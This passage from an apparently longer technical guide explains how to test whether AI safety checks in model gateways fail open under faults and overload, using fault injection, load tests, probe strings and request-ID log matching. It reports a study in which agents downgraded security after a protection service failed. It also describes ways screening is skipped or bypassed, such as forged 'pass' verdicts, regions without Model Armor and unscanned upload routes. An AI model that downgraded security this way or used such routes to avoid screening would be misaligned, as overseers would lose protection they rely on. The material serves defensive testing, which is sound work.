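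A service mesh may have its own timeouts and retries, in which case the gateway receives an error from the mesh, or no error, instead of the fault the tester chose. Proxies also can't inject faults into checks that don't use the network. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes an AI gateway that runs keyword and personal-data filters internally and sends text to an outside moderation service for other checks. Cutting the network would disable the moderation service but leave the keyword filter working.

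Some fault-injection proxies run automatically each time a developer changes the code. The documentation of AgentBreak, a proxy for model APIs, has an example that accepts the new code if its resilience score is at least 60. That threshold may be reasonable when failures only make an agent less useful. For a safety check, an overall score can hide one fault that makes the check fail open among many that make it fail closed, so a single unscreened answer should be enough to reject the change.

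Killing the check's process or container produces a real crash with its side effects. A container is an isolated package in which an operator runs a program, and Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, restarts those that die. Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos are open-source tools that can kill them. This creates two situations that a proxy imitates badly. The gateway briefly keeps sending calls to a dead copy, and a new copy may accept calls before the guard model has loaded. In the example service, the tester has to kill both copies of a check, because killing only one overloads the other, which is a different fault.

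Killing a container can't make a check return a wrong verdict, and it doesn't let the tester choose which requests go without a verdict. Customers of a hosted moderation API can't use this method because they have no access to the supplier's containers.

Some faults appear only at the next restart. One experiment in Open Data Hub's *failure modes*, a set of experiments for an open-source AI platform, overwrites the configuration for serving models with an invalid address. Models that are already running continue normally, but new ones fail to start. A tester who corrupted a safety check's configuration this way and looked immediately afterwards would find nothing wrong. The experiment's steady-state check only confirms that the configuration object exists, so the tester would have to replace that check to learn anything about screening.

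The shared gateway is the outermost injection point. Taking it down removes both of the example service's checks at once and shows how the application in front of it responds. If the application has a fallback address that leads directly to the main model, users keep getting answers, all of them unscreened. This test covers the whole product but doesn't identify which line of code is responsible.

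A customer who rents the gateway has fewer places to inject faults. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a gateway that screens prompts, responses or both with Llama Guard. Llama Guard runs on Cloudflare's own platform, so the customer can't put a proxy between it and the gateway. The customer can still create faults through settings, for example by revoking a test account's key. On Google Cloud, the customer can also send a request through a region where Model Armor isn't available, which should skip the screening according to Google's documentation.

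Faults in the main model belong in the plan too. Many gateways send a request to a second supplier when the first is down. If the first supplier filters text on its own platform and the second does not, the switch removes the filter even though no safety check has failed.

### Limiting the number of combinations

Thirteen faults in four time patterns make 52 tests for one check and 104 for two. If both checks can fail at once, there are another 2,704 combinations, and each further component multiplies the number. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) notes that testing every combination is impractical in systems with many services. The methods for avoiding exhaustive testing come from research on ordinary distributed systems, not on AI safety checks.

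Gremlin, which Heorhiadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, manipulates the network traffic between services. The tester describes an outage, and Gremlin simulates it by delaying, dropping or changing messages. One test can cover every fault inside a service that has the same effect on its messages. The tester must choose the outages, however, and may not think of the one that matters.

Lineage-driven fault injection (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) chooses faults by working backward from a run that ended correctly. It traces what the correct result depended on and injects only faults that could have prevented that result. The 2015 paper evaluated the method on protocols for managing distributed data, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers the principle applicable to AI agents.

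Suppose the example service has eight components, including a guard model, a backup classifier, an account database and a log store. Any one or more of them could fail at once, which makes 255 combinations. In a run without faults, the guard model blocks a harmful prompt without depending on the log store, so the tester disables the guard model first. The backup classifier then blocks the prompt, so the next test disables both, and this prompt needs two tests instead of 255.

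The saving depends on a complete record of what the block relied on. If the guard model and the backup load their settings from the same storage but the record omits that storage, the method will never select a storage fault to inject, even though that one fault would disable both.

Filibuster, which Meiklejohn and colleagues presented in *Service-Level Fault Injection Testing* (2021), builds on developers' existing tests. It runs a test without faults to find the calls between services, then repeats the test with those calls failing. When a failure leads to a new call, such as one to a backup classifier, Filibuster tests failures of that call too. It skips combinations of failures whose result follows from tests it has already run. The developers still have to specify how the system should behave when a call fails. If their original test only requires an answer to arrive, a gateway that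 fails open will pass every run.

Testers can also vary when they inject a fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also cites Legolas, a 2024 tool by Wu, Pan and Huang that uses the state of the running program to decide when to inject a fault. Legolas found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems. For a safety check, states worth trying include start-up, a change of model version, and when a circuit breaker starts letting calls through again.

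### What fault injection in AI agents has measured

Researchers have applied these methods to AI agents, but mostly to test whether an agent still completes its task. AgentChaos has 65 fault settings. Of these, 48 apply one of six kinds of fault (server errors, timeouts, and empty, truncated, corrupted or wrongly structured replies) to either the text of a model's reply or its tool calls, in one of the four time patterns described above. The other 17 combine faults or place them at particular positions in a run.

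Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four main models on seven benchmarks and measured how far the share of solved tasks fell. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the drop averaged 48.6 percentage points for MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed pipeline, and 18.5 points for EvoMAC, which has an evolutionary design. Truncated replies did the most damage, and attempts to diagnose them were right only 4.3 percent of the time.

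In the project page's figures, MapCoder is the most fragile of the four systems with all four models, but the order of the other three varies by model. The figures only partly support the page's claim that the ranking is the same with every main model and that an agent's design therefore determines its robustness.

The AgentChaos scenario closest to a safeguard is "content filter", which strips the tool calls from a reply and inserts a filter message. This imitates a filter blocking something, but testing fail-open behaviour requires a filter that has stopped working. Since the tool can intercept any model with an OpenAI-compatible API, a team could in principle direct its faults at a guard model, if it kept them away from the main model's calls.

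Gupta's ReliabilityBench also measures task success. It defines eight faults, from connection resets to outdated data, and three intensities, at which about 5 to 10, 15 to 20 and 25 to 30 percent of tool calls fail. The 1,280 test episodes ran either without faults or at the middle intensity. Reliability fell by 7.5 percent for the simple agent design and by 10 percent for the one that reflects on its mistakes. When Gupta injected one kind of fault at a time, rate limits did the most harm.

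*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulates a failure of the main model's provider in the middle of a conversation. A proxy then sends the request to another provider, and a judge model checks whether the new answer still uses a fact from earlier in the conversation. Pandey and Singh's proxy preserved the context in 99.2 percent of 750 such switches, while a baseline proxy almost never did.

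That contrast is weak evidence about other products. The baseline forwards only the user's last message. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that runs such a proxy, call this the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM, a popular gateway, forwards the identical request, which would normally include the whole conversation.

The fault schedule is more useful for testing safety checks than the result. A fixed seed and a list of conversations and turns determine where each timeout, server error or rate limit occurs, so both proxies encounter the same failures. With a similar schedule, a team could test a gateway before and after a repair and attribute any change to the repair.

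*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) comes closer to what a safety test needs because it also counts silent failures, where the agent returns a wrong result and nothing detects it. In a controlled test of such failures, an agent system that verified its results had none, while systems without verification had more. The verifier can also fail, so its loss needs a separate test.

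### Tests that break the safeguard itself

Few published tests inject faults into a safeguard, though at least three appeared in 2026. The one described in most detail is AgentChaosBench, which is unrelated to AgentChaos. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. One fault was a forged verdict, in which the guardrail recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. This is the constant "allow" from the fault list. They ran each application on five inputs with this fault, for a total of 25 runs.

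The researchers then removed every sign of the injection from the traces (the step-by-step records of the runs) and had five language models diagnose them. Each model could name three possible faults per trace. No model identified more than one of the 25 forged verdicts, although all five recognised at least 23 of the 25 tool failures, which leave an explicit error in the trace. The models usually concluded that a run with a forged verdict had no fault.

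Giving the models a fault-free run of the same input for comparison didn't help. Zhang and colleagues explain that a working guardrail also returns "pass" on a benign input, so the two runs look alike. That explanation seems to conflict with their definition of the fault, in which the request violates the policy and a working guardrail would have blocked it. If some inputs were benign, no detector could have distinguished the forged verdicts on them from genuine ones, and the poor scores partly reflect the choice of inputs. A tester can avoid this problem by using only texts that the check has blocked while working normally.

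AgentChaosBench also can't show whether an application fails open, because the forged verdict itself lets the request through. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) does measure how a safeguard responds to faults. It evaluates an architecture that controls which privileged operations an agent may carry out. Under fault injection, the architecture failed closed in 87.5 percent of cases. Its benchmark also exposed four implementation defects that the researchers had not found by reviewing the design.

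The measured rate depended on the injection point. After a change to the implementation, one injected fault silently stopped taking effect, and the rate fell to 81.2 percent although the system was no less safe. It returned to 87.5 percent when the researchers extended the injection to the new code path. Faults injected inside a program can stop taking effect in this way whenever developers rewrite the surrounding code.

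*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tests what an agent does when it has to carry on after a safeguard fails. The researchers ran four language models on 12 workflow templates, made the first three calls to the main protection service fail, and recorded whether the agent then downgraded its security and whether it completed the task. In one part of the study, the agent received only a status describing the protection call as failed, incomplete or unknown. It downgraded security in 43 of 143, 44 of 143 and 48 of 142 cases respectively, so the wording made little difference overall.

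In the experiments on how faults and status messages affect security, agents that downgraded security still completed the task in 284 of 314 cases. A benchmark that scores only task success would count those 284 cases, about 90 percent of the downgrades, as good results. The same fault can also lead to different outcomes when a language model chooses how to respond to a protection failure, so each test probably needs repeating. In the status experiment, agents downgraded security in about 32 percent of cases, so a tester who ran only one case would have seen no downgrade more than two times out of three.

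## Overload and the share of requests that go unscreened

Delaying every verdict by 220 milliseconds shows a tester how the gateway handles late verdicts, but not how many verdicts would be late when traffic is heavy. An overloaded check returns verdicts as accurate as usual, but some arrive after the gateway has stopped waiting. If the service fails open, those requests go unscreened, and their share rises and falls with traffic. Someone can also overload the check deliberately, so overload may coincide with hostile traffic.

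Ordinary monitoring can miss this. A load balancer, the software that spreads requests over the copies of a service, regularly pings each copy and stops using those that don't answer. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, an article on practice at Amazon, Yanacek calls the ping the most important request a server receives, because losing a copy makes an overload worse. A safety check that prioritizes pings for this reason answers them promptly while users' texts wait in its queue, so it still appears healthy. The server also logs a late reply as a success, and only the client that gave up waiting records an error. Yanacek therefore distinguishes throughput, the number of requests sent to a server each second, from goodput, the number it handles correctly and soon enough for the client to use.

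### How lateness grows with load

Take one copy of the example service's input check. It processes μ = 100 requests a second, so each takes 10 milliseconds on average, and λ requests a second reach it. A request that finds n others ahead of it has to wait for n + 1 completions, theirs and its own. The chance of finding exactly n others is (1 − U)Uⁿ, where U = λ/μ is the share of time the copy is busy. Myers, in *CS 547 Lecture 13*, notes for a university course, combines these two facts into a probability density for the response time t:

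```
f(t) = sum over n of (1 − U)Uⁿ · μe^(−μt) · (μt)ⁿ/n!
     = (1 − U) · μe^(−μt) · e^(Uμt)
     = (μ − λ) · e^(−(μ − λ)t)
```

The second line follows because the sum over n is the standard series for e^(Uμt). Integrating the last line gives the probability that a response takes longer than t, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

With a timeout of 200 milliseconds, about 1.8 percent of verdicts are late when each copy of a check receives 80 requests a second, 37 percent at 95 and 82 percent at 99. The example service averages 116 requests a second over two copies, so each receives 58 and only 0.02 percent of verdicts are late. If traffic climbs to 160, each copy receives 80. A further rise of 19 percent, to 190, brings each copy to 95 and multiplies the late share by about twenty. Every request passes through both checks, so the same peak can overload both.

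The exponent depends on the spare capacity μ − λ, in requests a second, and not on the percentage of time the copy is busy. A check that was ten times as fast and also 95 percent busy would have 50 requests a second to spare and return 0.005 percent of its verdicts late. To keep late verdicts below one in a thousand, each copy in the example needs about 35 requests a second of spare capacity, so the operator should add a third copy once traffic passes about 130 requests a second.

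The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, that processing times follow an exponential distribution, that the copy handles one text at a time in order of arrival, and that the queue has no limit. It also assumes that the check still processes a text after the gateway has stopped waiting for the verdict. Finally, it requires λ to be smaller than μ. That condition fails if one of the two copies crashes at average traffic, because the other then receives 116 requests a second and completes 100. Its backlog passes 20 requests, or 200 milliseconds of work, in just over a second. After that, nearly every verdict is late, although the copy still produces 100 a second.

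Guard models usually run on GPUs that process several texts in one batch. *Opir* (2026) measured a median latency of 98 milliseconds per text for an eight-billion-parameter guard model from Nvidia, and a throughput of 62 texts a second. A server handling one text at a time at that speed would manage about ten a second, so a check's capacity can't be calculated from its latency alone. With batching, response times tend to rise slowly at first and then steeply near capacity, so the formula probably overstates lateness at moderate load. Bursts in real traffic bias it toward understating lateness. The calculation shows roughly how lateness grows with load, but operators have to measure the actual figures on their own systems.

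### Guard latency and the choice of timeout

Whether a 200-millisecond timeout is sensible depends on the guard. Opir's small classifiers had median times of about 9 to 26 milliseconds on inputs of 1,024 tokens. In *BabelSafe* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B took about 0.1 seconds per text on average, but Qwen3Guard 8B took 0.29 to 0.37 seconds, depending on the benchmark. On that hardware, a gateway with a 200-millisecond limit would probably time out before most of Qwen3Guard's verdicts arrived, even with no queue. Images take longer than text. *Protect* (2025) gives a median of 107 milliseconds to reach a safety label for an image and 65 for a text. Figures from different papers are only a rough guide. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns that differences in hardware, batch size and settings rule out direct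 comparison.

Medians and averages are also the wrong basis for setting a timeout, because a timeout cuts off the slowest calls. One version of the small guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has a median latency of 41 milliseconds, but its 99th percentile is 326 milliseconds, meaning that 99 percent of calls finish within that time. A timeout of 200 milliseconds is almost five times the median, but it would still cut off more than 1 percent of calls before they returned a verdict.

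*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial guard, reports a sharper split in response times. About 90 percent of requests need only a first stage and finish within 60 milliseconds. The rest go through a second analysis, which brings the 95th percentile to 571 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond timeout would leave roughly that last tenth unscreened, and these are presumably the texts that are hardest for the first stage to classify. If so, the unscreened requests would be riskier than a random sample.

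Most published latencies are for checks running under little or no load. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* timed each model on 450 prompts, one request at a time, so no queue could form. The Gate AI figures exclude saturation, bursts and cold starts. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) varied the load. Its 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second to 104 at 50, well within a 200-millisecond limit. The measurements stop at 50 requests a second, so they don't show the load at which the guard fails.

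A very long timeout does not solve the problem, because requests that hang keep occupying threads. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of ten servers with 1,000 threads in total, where 5 percent of requests hang until a 100-second deadline. Those requests alone would need 5,000 threads, so about 80 percent of all requests fail. A gateway that waits a long time for a stuck safety check can run out of threads in the same way.

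### Retries

Many gateways retry a call that has timed out. This helps if the network lost a packet, but if the check is overloaded, the retry joins the first attempt in its queue. If λ requests arrive each second and each call is retried at most once, the check receives λ × (1 + the share of first calls that time out) calls a second.

According to the queueing formula, retries lower the load the check can sustain. If retries arrive at random like new requests, a copy with a nominal capacity of 100 calls a second that receives 80 original requests a second settles at about 82 calls a second. Above roughly 81 original requests a second, the load has no stable level, because late verdicts cause retries, which make more verdicts late.

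In *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, Brooker (2023), an engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, found the same effect in a simulation of an ordinary server. The server was busy 80 percent of the time and always caught up after a slow request. When he made clients retry after 15 milliseconds, more than 15 times the server's own 99th-percentile latency, the queue grew without bound.

Retries multiply when several layers make them. In Google's example, three layers each try up to four times, so one user action can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on the service beneath them. In a chat product, the app, the gateway and the client library could each retry, possibly without the team knowing about all of them. One remedy is a retry budget. Google suggests, for instance, limiting a process to 60 retries a minute and, once it reaches that limit, letting calls fail instead of retrying them.

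### Load shedding and queue limits

A check that sheds load rejects requests it can't judge in time and uses its capacity for the others. The table compares a copy of the check that has an unlimited queue with one that holds at most 15 requests, including the one in progress, and immediately rejects any more. Both columns are calculated under the assumptions above, without retries.

| Requests a second per copy | Without a timely verdict, unlimited queue | Without a timely verdict, at most 15 requests |
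|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 80 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 14% | 3.3% |
| 95 | 37% | 5.3% |
| 99 | 82% | 7.3% |
| 120 | Nearly all, once the queue has built up | 21% |

The limit makes a large difference near capacity, but rejected requests still get no verdict, so if the gateway fails open, they go unscreened just as late ones do. A copy that receives 120 requests a second can screen at most 100 of them, so at least 17 percent get no verdict however it manages its queue. Rejections come quickly, though, which leaves the gateway nearly all of its 200 milliseconds to try a backup classifier.

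The order in which requests are served also affects how many go unscreened. Uber's engineers describe how a first-in, first-out queue fills with requests that clients have already abandoned while fresh ones wait behind them. When overloaded, their system switches to serving the newest requests first. With that ordering, one surviving copy of the check could deliver usable verdicts for up to 86 percent of requests at 116 requests a second, compared with almost none if it served them in order of arrival. Yanacek recommends that clients include their time limit in each request, so that the server can discard requests it can no longer answer in time.

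Load shedding rejects requests quickly, so if a service counts rejections in its response times, the median may improve while screening gets worse. Yanacek also warns that shedding can keep processor use just below the level that triggers automatic scaling, so the service never adds machines.

The operator can prevent unscreened requests by limiting traffic at the gateway. If the gateway accepts only as many prompts as the checks can screen, the excess users get an error and everyone else gets a screened answer. Operators choose to fail open to keep the service available, and this limit gives up some of that availability.

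### When a circuit breaker removes the rest

At 95 requests a second per copy, 37 percent of verdicts are late and the other 63 percent still protect users. A circuit breaker can remove that remaining protection. Requests that arrive close together wait in the same queue, so late verdicts come in runs, and a breaker that opens after five consecutive failed calls will probably open within seconds. If its preset result is "allow", the gateway then approves everything for 30 seconds, about 5,700 requests at that traffic.

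Breakers usually test the service before they resume full traffic. Michael Haken of AWS describes a half-open state in which the breaker lets a small share of requests through and closes if the responses are healthy. An overloaded check is likely to pass this test because it has just had 30 seconds to clear its queue. The breaker then closes, full traffic returns, and late verdicts build up until the breaker opens again. If it opens after ten seconds, it is open three quarters of the time, and at least 75 percent of requests go unscreened instead of 37 percent.

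Haken also points out that a breaker covering a whole service can turn a small fault into a large one. If only one of the two copies is slow, a shared breaker can also stop calls to the healthy one, which is why Amazon gives its breakers a narrower scope. A breaker relieves the check whatever its preset result, so the queue clears just as fast with "block" or a backup classifier.

### After the peak

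Suppose traffic rises to 240 requests a second for five minutes and then falls back to 116. During the peak each copy receives 120 requests a second and completes 100, so 6,000 requests accumulate in each queue. The gateway has already timed out on nearly all of them, but the check still processes them in order.

InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* (2026) gives the time to clear a backlog as its size divided by the surplus, which is the processing rate minus the arrival rate. Here each copy has a surplus of 42 requests a second, so clearing the backlog takes 143 seconds after traffic returns to normal. During that time, practically every verdict is late, and more than 16,000 requests go unscreened even though both copies are running at full speed without a fault. A rule that discards requests older than 200 milliseconds would end this almost at once.

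Retrying each timed-out call once can prolong the overload indefinitely after the peak. While every call times out, average traffic of 58 requests a second per copy becomes 116 calls a second, which is more than a copy can process. The check handled this traffic easily before the peak, but it now stays overloaded until traffic falls below 50 requests a second per copy or someone intervenes. InfoQ reports that an order-processing system's payment service failed for about eight minutes. Retries raised the arrival rate to 2.5 times normal, and the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes after the repair, although every process was healthy.

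Crashes can further lower the traffic level at which a service recovers. In Google's example, a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second begins to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, traffic has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

### Running the load test

Pan observes that guard capacity is usually an afterthought, a fraction of the main model's, so the guard saturates first, and advises teams to load-test with the guardrails switched on. For the example service, a test could run as follows:

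1. Fix the number of copies of each check and switch off automatic scaling. Leave the timeouts, retries and circuit breaker as they are in production.
2. Send harmless prompts with the same mix of lengths as live traffic, first at 100 requests a second, then 120, 140 and so on to well beyond 200, the nominal capacity of two copies. Hold each step for several minutes, because a queue near capacity settles slowly.
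3. At each step, count at the gateway how many requests received a valid verdict in time, and how many of the others the service answered anyway.
4. Return to 116 requests a second and keep counting until the unscreened share is back where it started.
5. Repeat the test with one sudden jump in traffic, and again at constant traffic while removing a copy of the check.

If the main model reaches capacity before the output check does, the check never receives the intended load. The tester can avoid this by replacing the model with a program that returns prepared answers after a realistic delay. Testing the service well past its breaking point is worthwhile, because Yanacek advises engineers who haven't done so to assume that it will fail in the least desirable way.

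The load generator must not wait for replies before sending more requests. In a closed model, each simulated user sends a request and waits for the answer before sending the next. In an open model, requests start at a set rate, regardless of whether earlier ones have finished. (These terms are unrelated to failing open.) Grafana's *Open and closed models*, documentation for the load-testing tool k6, gives the example of a page that takes six seconds to respond. In a minute, the page receives 10 requests from one waiting user, and 60 from a generator set to one request a second.

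A load generator that waits for each reply before sending its next request slows down when the service does, so it never sends the requests that would have waited longest. Engineers call this coordinated omission. Suppose ten simulated users call one copy of the check directly, each sending a new request as soon as the last is answered. The queue never holds more than ten requests, so the tester sees the copy process 100 requests a second, with replies taking about 100 milliseconds and only 0.5 percent taking longer than 200. If real users sent 99 requests a second at random times, 82 percent of replies would take longer than 200 milliseconds. The gap was similar in Brooker's simulation, where the 99th percentile latency was below 1 millisecond with a single waiting client and above 25 with independent arrivals, on the same server and at the same average load.

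Sending requests at perfectly even intervals also understates the problem. With one copy receiving 95 requests a second, about 14 percent of verdicts are late when requests are evenly spaced, compared with 37 percent when they arrive at random. k6 can send requests at a constant or rising rate, and the tester can add random gaps or replay the timing of recorded traffic.

The test produces a graph of the share of requests that go unscreened against requests per second, with a second line for the share that the service refuses. If the service fails closed, the unscreened share stays at zero at every load while the refused share rises. If it fails open, the unscreened share starts to rise once traffic exceeds what the checks can handle, and a sudden jump towards 100 percent suggests that a circuit breaker has opened.

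## Telling whether a request was really screened

The load test counts the requests that the service answered without a valid verdict, but a tester can't get that count from the answers alone. A normal answer looks the same whether the check approved the request or never received it. A refusal may come from the check, from the gateway's error handler, or from the main model, which refuses some requests by itself.

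The tester therefore needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an observed outcome is a pass or a failure. For each check, it has to distinguish five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the user receives | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by verdict | An answer | An "allow" for this request, received before delivery |
| Blocked by verdict | A refusal | A "block" for this request |
| Blocked by error | A refusal or an error message | A timeout or error, and no verdict |
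| Allowed without a verdict | An answer | A delivery with no matching verdict |
| Handled in a degraded mode | An answer, a refusal or a reduced service | A verdict from the backup, or a record that the gateway switched modes |

If the main model refuses a request, the request got past the input check, so it belongs in the first or fourth row. An answer delivered despite a "block" also belongs in the fourth row.

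The operator's specified policy determines which outcome counts as a pass. If the check is disabled, a service that is supposed to fail closed passes if every request ends as "blocked by error". If some requests still end as "allowed by verdict", the injected fault probably never reached them, or a retry succeeded.

### Probe items

Antivirus companies had a similar problem, because customers wanted to check that their scanner was running but nobody wanted to send them real viruses. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR instead distributes a harmless 68-character file that most scanners report as if it were a virus. Spam filters have an equivalent, a line of text published in Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE*.

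A probe item shows whether a safety check really screened a request. It is a harmless test input that the check reliably blocks when the check is working. If the check has a blocklist, the tester can add a meaningless string such as `PROBE-INPUT-7Q4X`, which no user will type by accident.

A supplier can also provide the string. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a string that made the API return a refusal, so they could test how their application handled it. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string no longer worked as of May 2026, but while it did, anyone who could get it into a prompt could force a refusal. That risk is also a reason for operators to keep their own probe strings private.

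A blocked probe shows only that the check is running. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the EICAR file as a utility for checking that security software is installed and active. A scanner that detects the file may still miss real viruses. If a check compares each text with a blocklist before running its classifier, the tester needs a text that only the classifier would block, because the check will block a listed string even when the classifier has crashed.

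Where the probe appears can also affect whether a scanner detects it. Abrams (1999) reported that most virus scanners ignored the EICAR string if any other characters came before it. A gateway that adds a system prompt or a timestamp before the user's text could defeat an exact-match probe in the same way. EICAR also offers its file inside a zip archive and inside a nested one, to show how deep a scanner looks. In a chat product, the tester can put the probe in an earlier message, an uploaded file or a tool result. API7's gateway, for example, has a setting that limits the input check to the latest turn. When it is on, a probe in an earlier turn reaches the model unchecked by design.

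### Control runs and the echo model

Each probe needs a control run without the fault. If the service blocks the probe in the control run but answers it during the fault, the fault caused the change. If the service answers it both times, the check was not blocking it even without the fault. Someone may have removed the string from the blocklist, or the check may be set to log only. Without the control run, the tester would wrongly blame the gateway's error handling in this case.

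The tester should also send a harmless prompt in both runs. If the test account's key has expired, the service refuses everything, and a tester who sent only the probe could mistake its refusal for evidence that the check is working.

The main model's own refusals are harder to rule out. Many guard models have no blocklist, so the probe has to be text that the guard model flags, and the main model may refuse the same text. If it does so when the gateway has failed open, the tester wrongly records a block.

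To tell whether a request was screened, a tester can replace the main model with a program that echoes its input. The echo program never refuses, so any refusal comes from somewhere else in the serving path. llm-d's *vLLM Simulator* describes one such program, which replaces vLLM, a common server for running language models. It accepts requests in OpenAI's format and, in echo mode, returns the user's last message. Genkit, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an echo model that returns the whole request as the main model would have received it, so the tester can also see whether a filter removed what it should have. Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, also has an "echo" option, but it makes no API calls, so a test that uses it never reaches the gateway or its checks.

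Echoing returns the probe in the answer, so the output check may block it and hide that the input check was down. The tester can avoid this by using two strings, each on only one check's blocklist. A prompt containing the output check's string then passes the input check and returns in the echo, which the output check should block. If both checks use the same guard model, the tester can instead have the llm-d simulator return a stored answer to a known prompt, so that a harmless question produces text the output check should block.

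On a platform such as Azure OpenAI, the supplier runs the filter and the model together, so the customer can't swap the model and has to rely on the traces described below.

### One probe under three conditions

Suppose the tester replaces the example service's main model with an echo server and adds `PROBE-INPUT-7Q4X` to the input check's blocklist only. In each of three conditions, the tester sends the probe and then a harmless question:

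| Input check | Probe | Harmless question | What reaches the echo server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Refused | Echoed | The question |
| Down, gateway fails open | Echoed | Echoed | Both |
| Down, gateway fails closed | Refused | Refused | Neither |

By sending both the probe and the question, a tester can distinguish a healthy check, a gateway that fails open, and a gateway that fails closed. The probe alone wouldn't distinguish a healthy check from a gateway that fails closed, unless the gateway words its two refusals differently, and the question alone wouldn't distinguish a healthy check from a gateway that fails open.

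If the test used the real main model and a harmful request instead of the probe, the user could see a refusal in all three conditions and would then be unable to tell the unsafe gateway from the safe one.

A degraded mode can produce the same results as either of the first two rows. If the backup classifier blocks the probe, the check looks healthy. If the backup doesn't recognize the probe, the gateway appears to fail open even though the backup screened the text. The tester should add the probe to the backup's blocklist too, and have the gateway record which component gave each verdict.

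### Evidence in the response

Some suppliers mark the source of a refusal. The current version of the Anthropic page lists three kinds. A refusal by the streaming classifiers has the stop reason "refusal" and includes a policy category. A failed validation check returns an HTTP 400 error, and a refusal by the model itself is ordinary text. The classifiers' refusals return the success code 200 and count as succeeded in batch jobs, so monitoring based on error rates will miss them.

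Approvals seldom carry an equivalent mark showing that screening ran. Because Google's platform can skip Model Armor and still process the request, Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that a successful response with no block signal does not prove the request was screened. It recommends turning on Google's logging and keeping track of skipped or failed screening separately from clean decisions.

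The choice of assertion in Promptfoo matters for the same reason. Its `guardrails` assertion passes when the response has no flag. As Promptfoo explains, the assertion reads a field in the response and does not run a guardrail, so a harmless prompt passes whether Model Armor approved it or was absent. The tester needs the opposite assertion, `not-guardrails`, which passes only when the response has a flag and therefore fails on a probe if the check is missing. A flag doesn't prove that the platform blocked anything, since a check that only inspects may also raise one.

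A tester who wants more detail can call Model Armor directly. The response shows whether each filter ran, and Promptfoo advises treating partial, failed or skipped runs as indeterminate, not clean. But a direct call, like an accuracy benchmark, bypasses the product's own code, so Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* advises testing the deployed application at least once.

A probe can reveal unfiltered output on a platform with a built-in filter. In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a post on Microsoft's developer forum, henry_coding101 (2025) describes adding a Cantonese term for self-harm to a custom blocklist. Azure OpenAI blocked prompts containing the term but delivered an answer containing it, with the normal finish reason and Microsoft's marker for unfiltered text.

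The same response included a complete set of clean results for the prompt, so a developer who looked only there would have concluded that screening worked. It also used both of Microsoft's object names, with the marker in `content_filter_result` and an empty `content_filter_results` beside it. This is one user's report, and nobody in the thread established the cause.

### Logs, counts and request identifiers

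An operator's records can show more than the response does. In API7's gateway, when a guardrail fails open, the request's usage record includes a bypass reason such as `lakera_timeout`. When a guardrail fails closed, the metrics label the result "blocked", just as they would for a real policy match, and only a separate error label shows that the cause was an outage. One request can have both a bypass reason and a blocked mark, for instance if the input check failed open and the output check later blocked the answer.

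These records still have gaps. API7 documents that no guardrail applies to its routes for uploading and downloading files, even if every guardrail is set to fail closed. The usage records for those routes don't mark the missing screening, so an operator who searched for bypass reasons would find none and might assume that everything was screened. The gateway also records no bypass when a streamed answer exceeds its buffer and the operator has chosen to release such answers unscanned. API7 cautions that an empty bypass field does not prove that every byte was screened. The tester should therefore look for a positive record of each verdict rather than infer one from the absence of an error.

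Logging can also fail. *The EICAR Test File* (Stevens, 2015) recommends using the test file to check that antivirus alerts reach the central logging system, and a probe can check a safety service's logging in the same way. If the block from the control run does not appear in the log, a lack of entries during the fault is not evidence of whether requests were screened.

The simplest test on the records is to compare the number of "allow" verdicts with the number of delivered answers. If the records are complete and there are fewer verdicts than answers, some answers went out unscreened. Equal totals prove much less. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmless prompts through a gateway that fails open, and it delivers 1,000 answers:

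- For 920 prompts, the input check returns one verdict in time.
- For 40, the first verdict is late and a retry succeeds, so the check logs two verdicts each.
- For the last 40, the gateway can't connect to the check at all.

The check has logged 920 + 80 = 1,000 verdicts, so the totals match even though 40 answers were not screened. Streaming can distort the totals further because API7's gateway may record several checks for one streamed response.

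Request identifiers solve this problem. The gateway gives each request a unique identifier when it arrives, sends it along with every call to a check, and writes it into the record of every verdict and every delivery. The tester can then join the records:

```
for each delivered request id:
    for each required check:
        if the gateway has no "allow" from that check
           for this id, received before delivery:
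            report id as unscreened
```

In the example, this finds the 40 prompts without a verdict. It also finds answers that the gateway delivered despite a "block", and verdicts that arrived after the gateway had stopped waiting. The records should come from the gateway, because the check's own log would show a late verdict as a success.

With a hash of the text (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes) in each record, the tester can detect a verdict that belongs to another user's prompt. If the gateway has an "allow" for an identifier that is missing from the check's log, some component between them generated the approval itself, as Gemini CLI's enforcer does when its model is unavailable.

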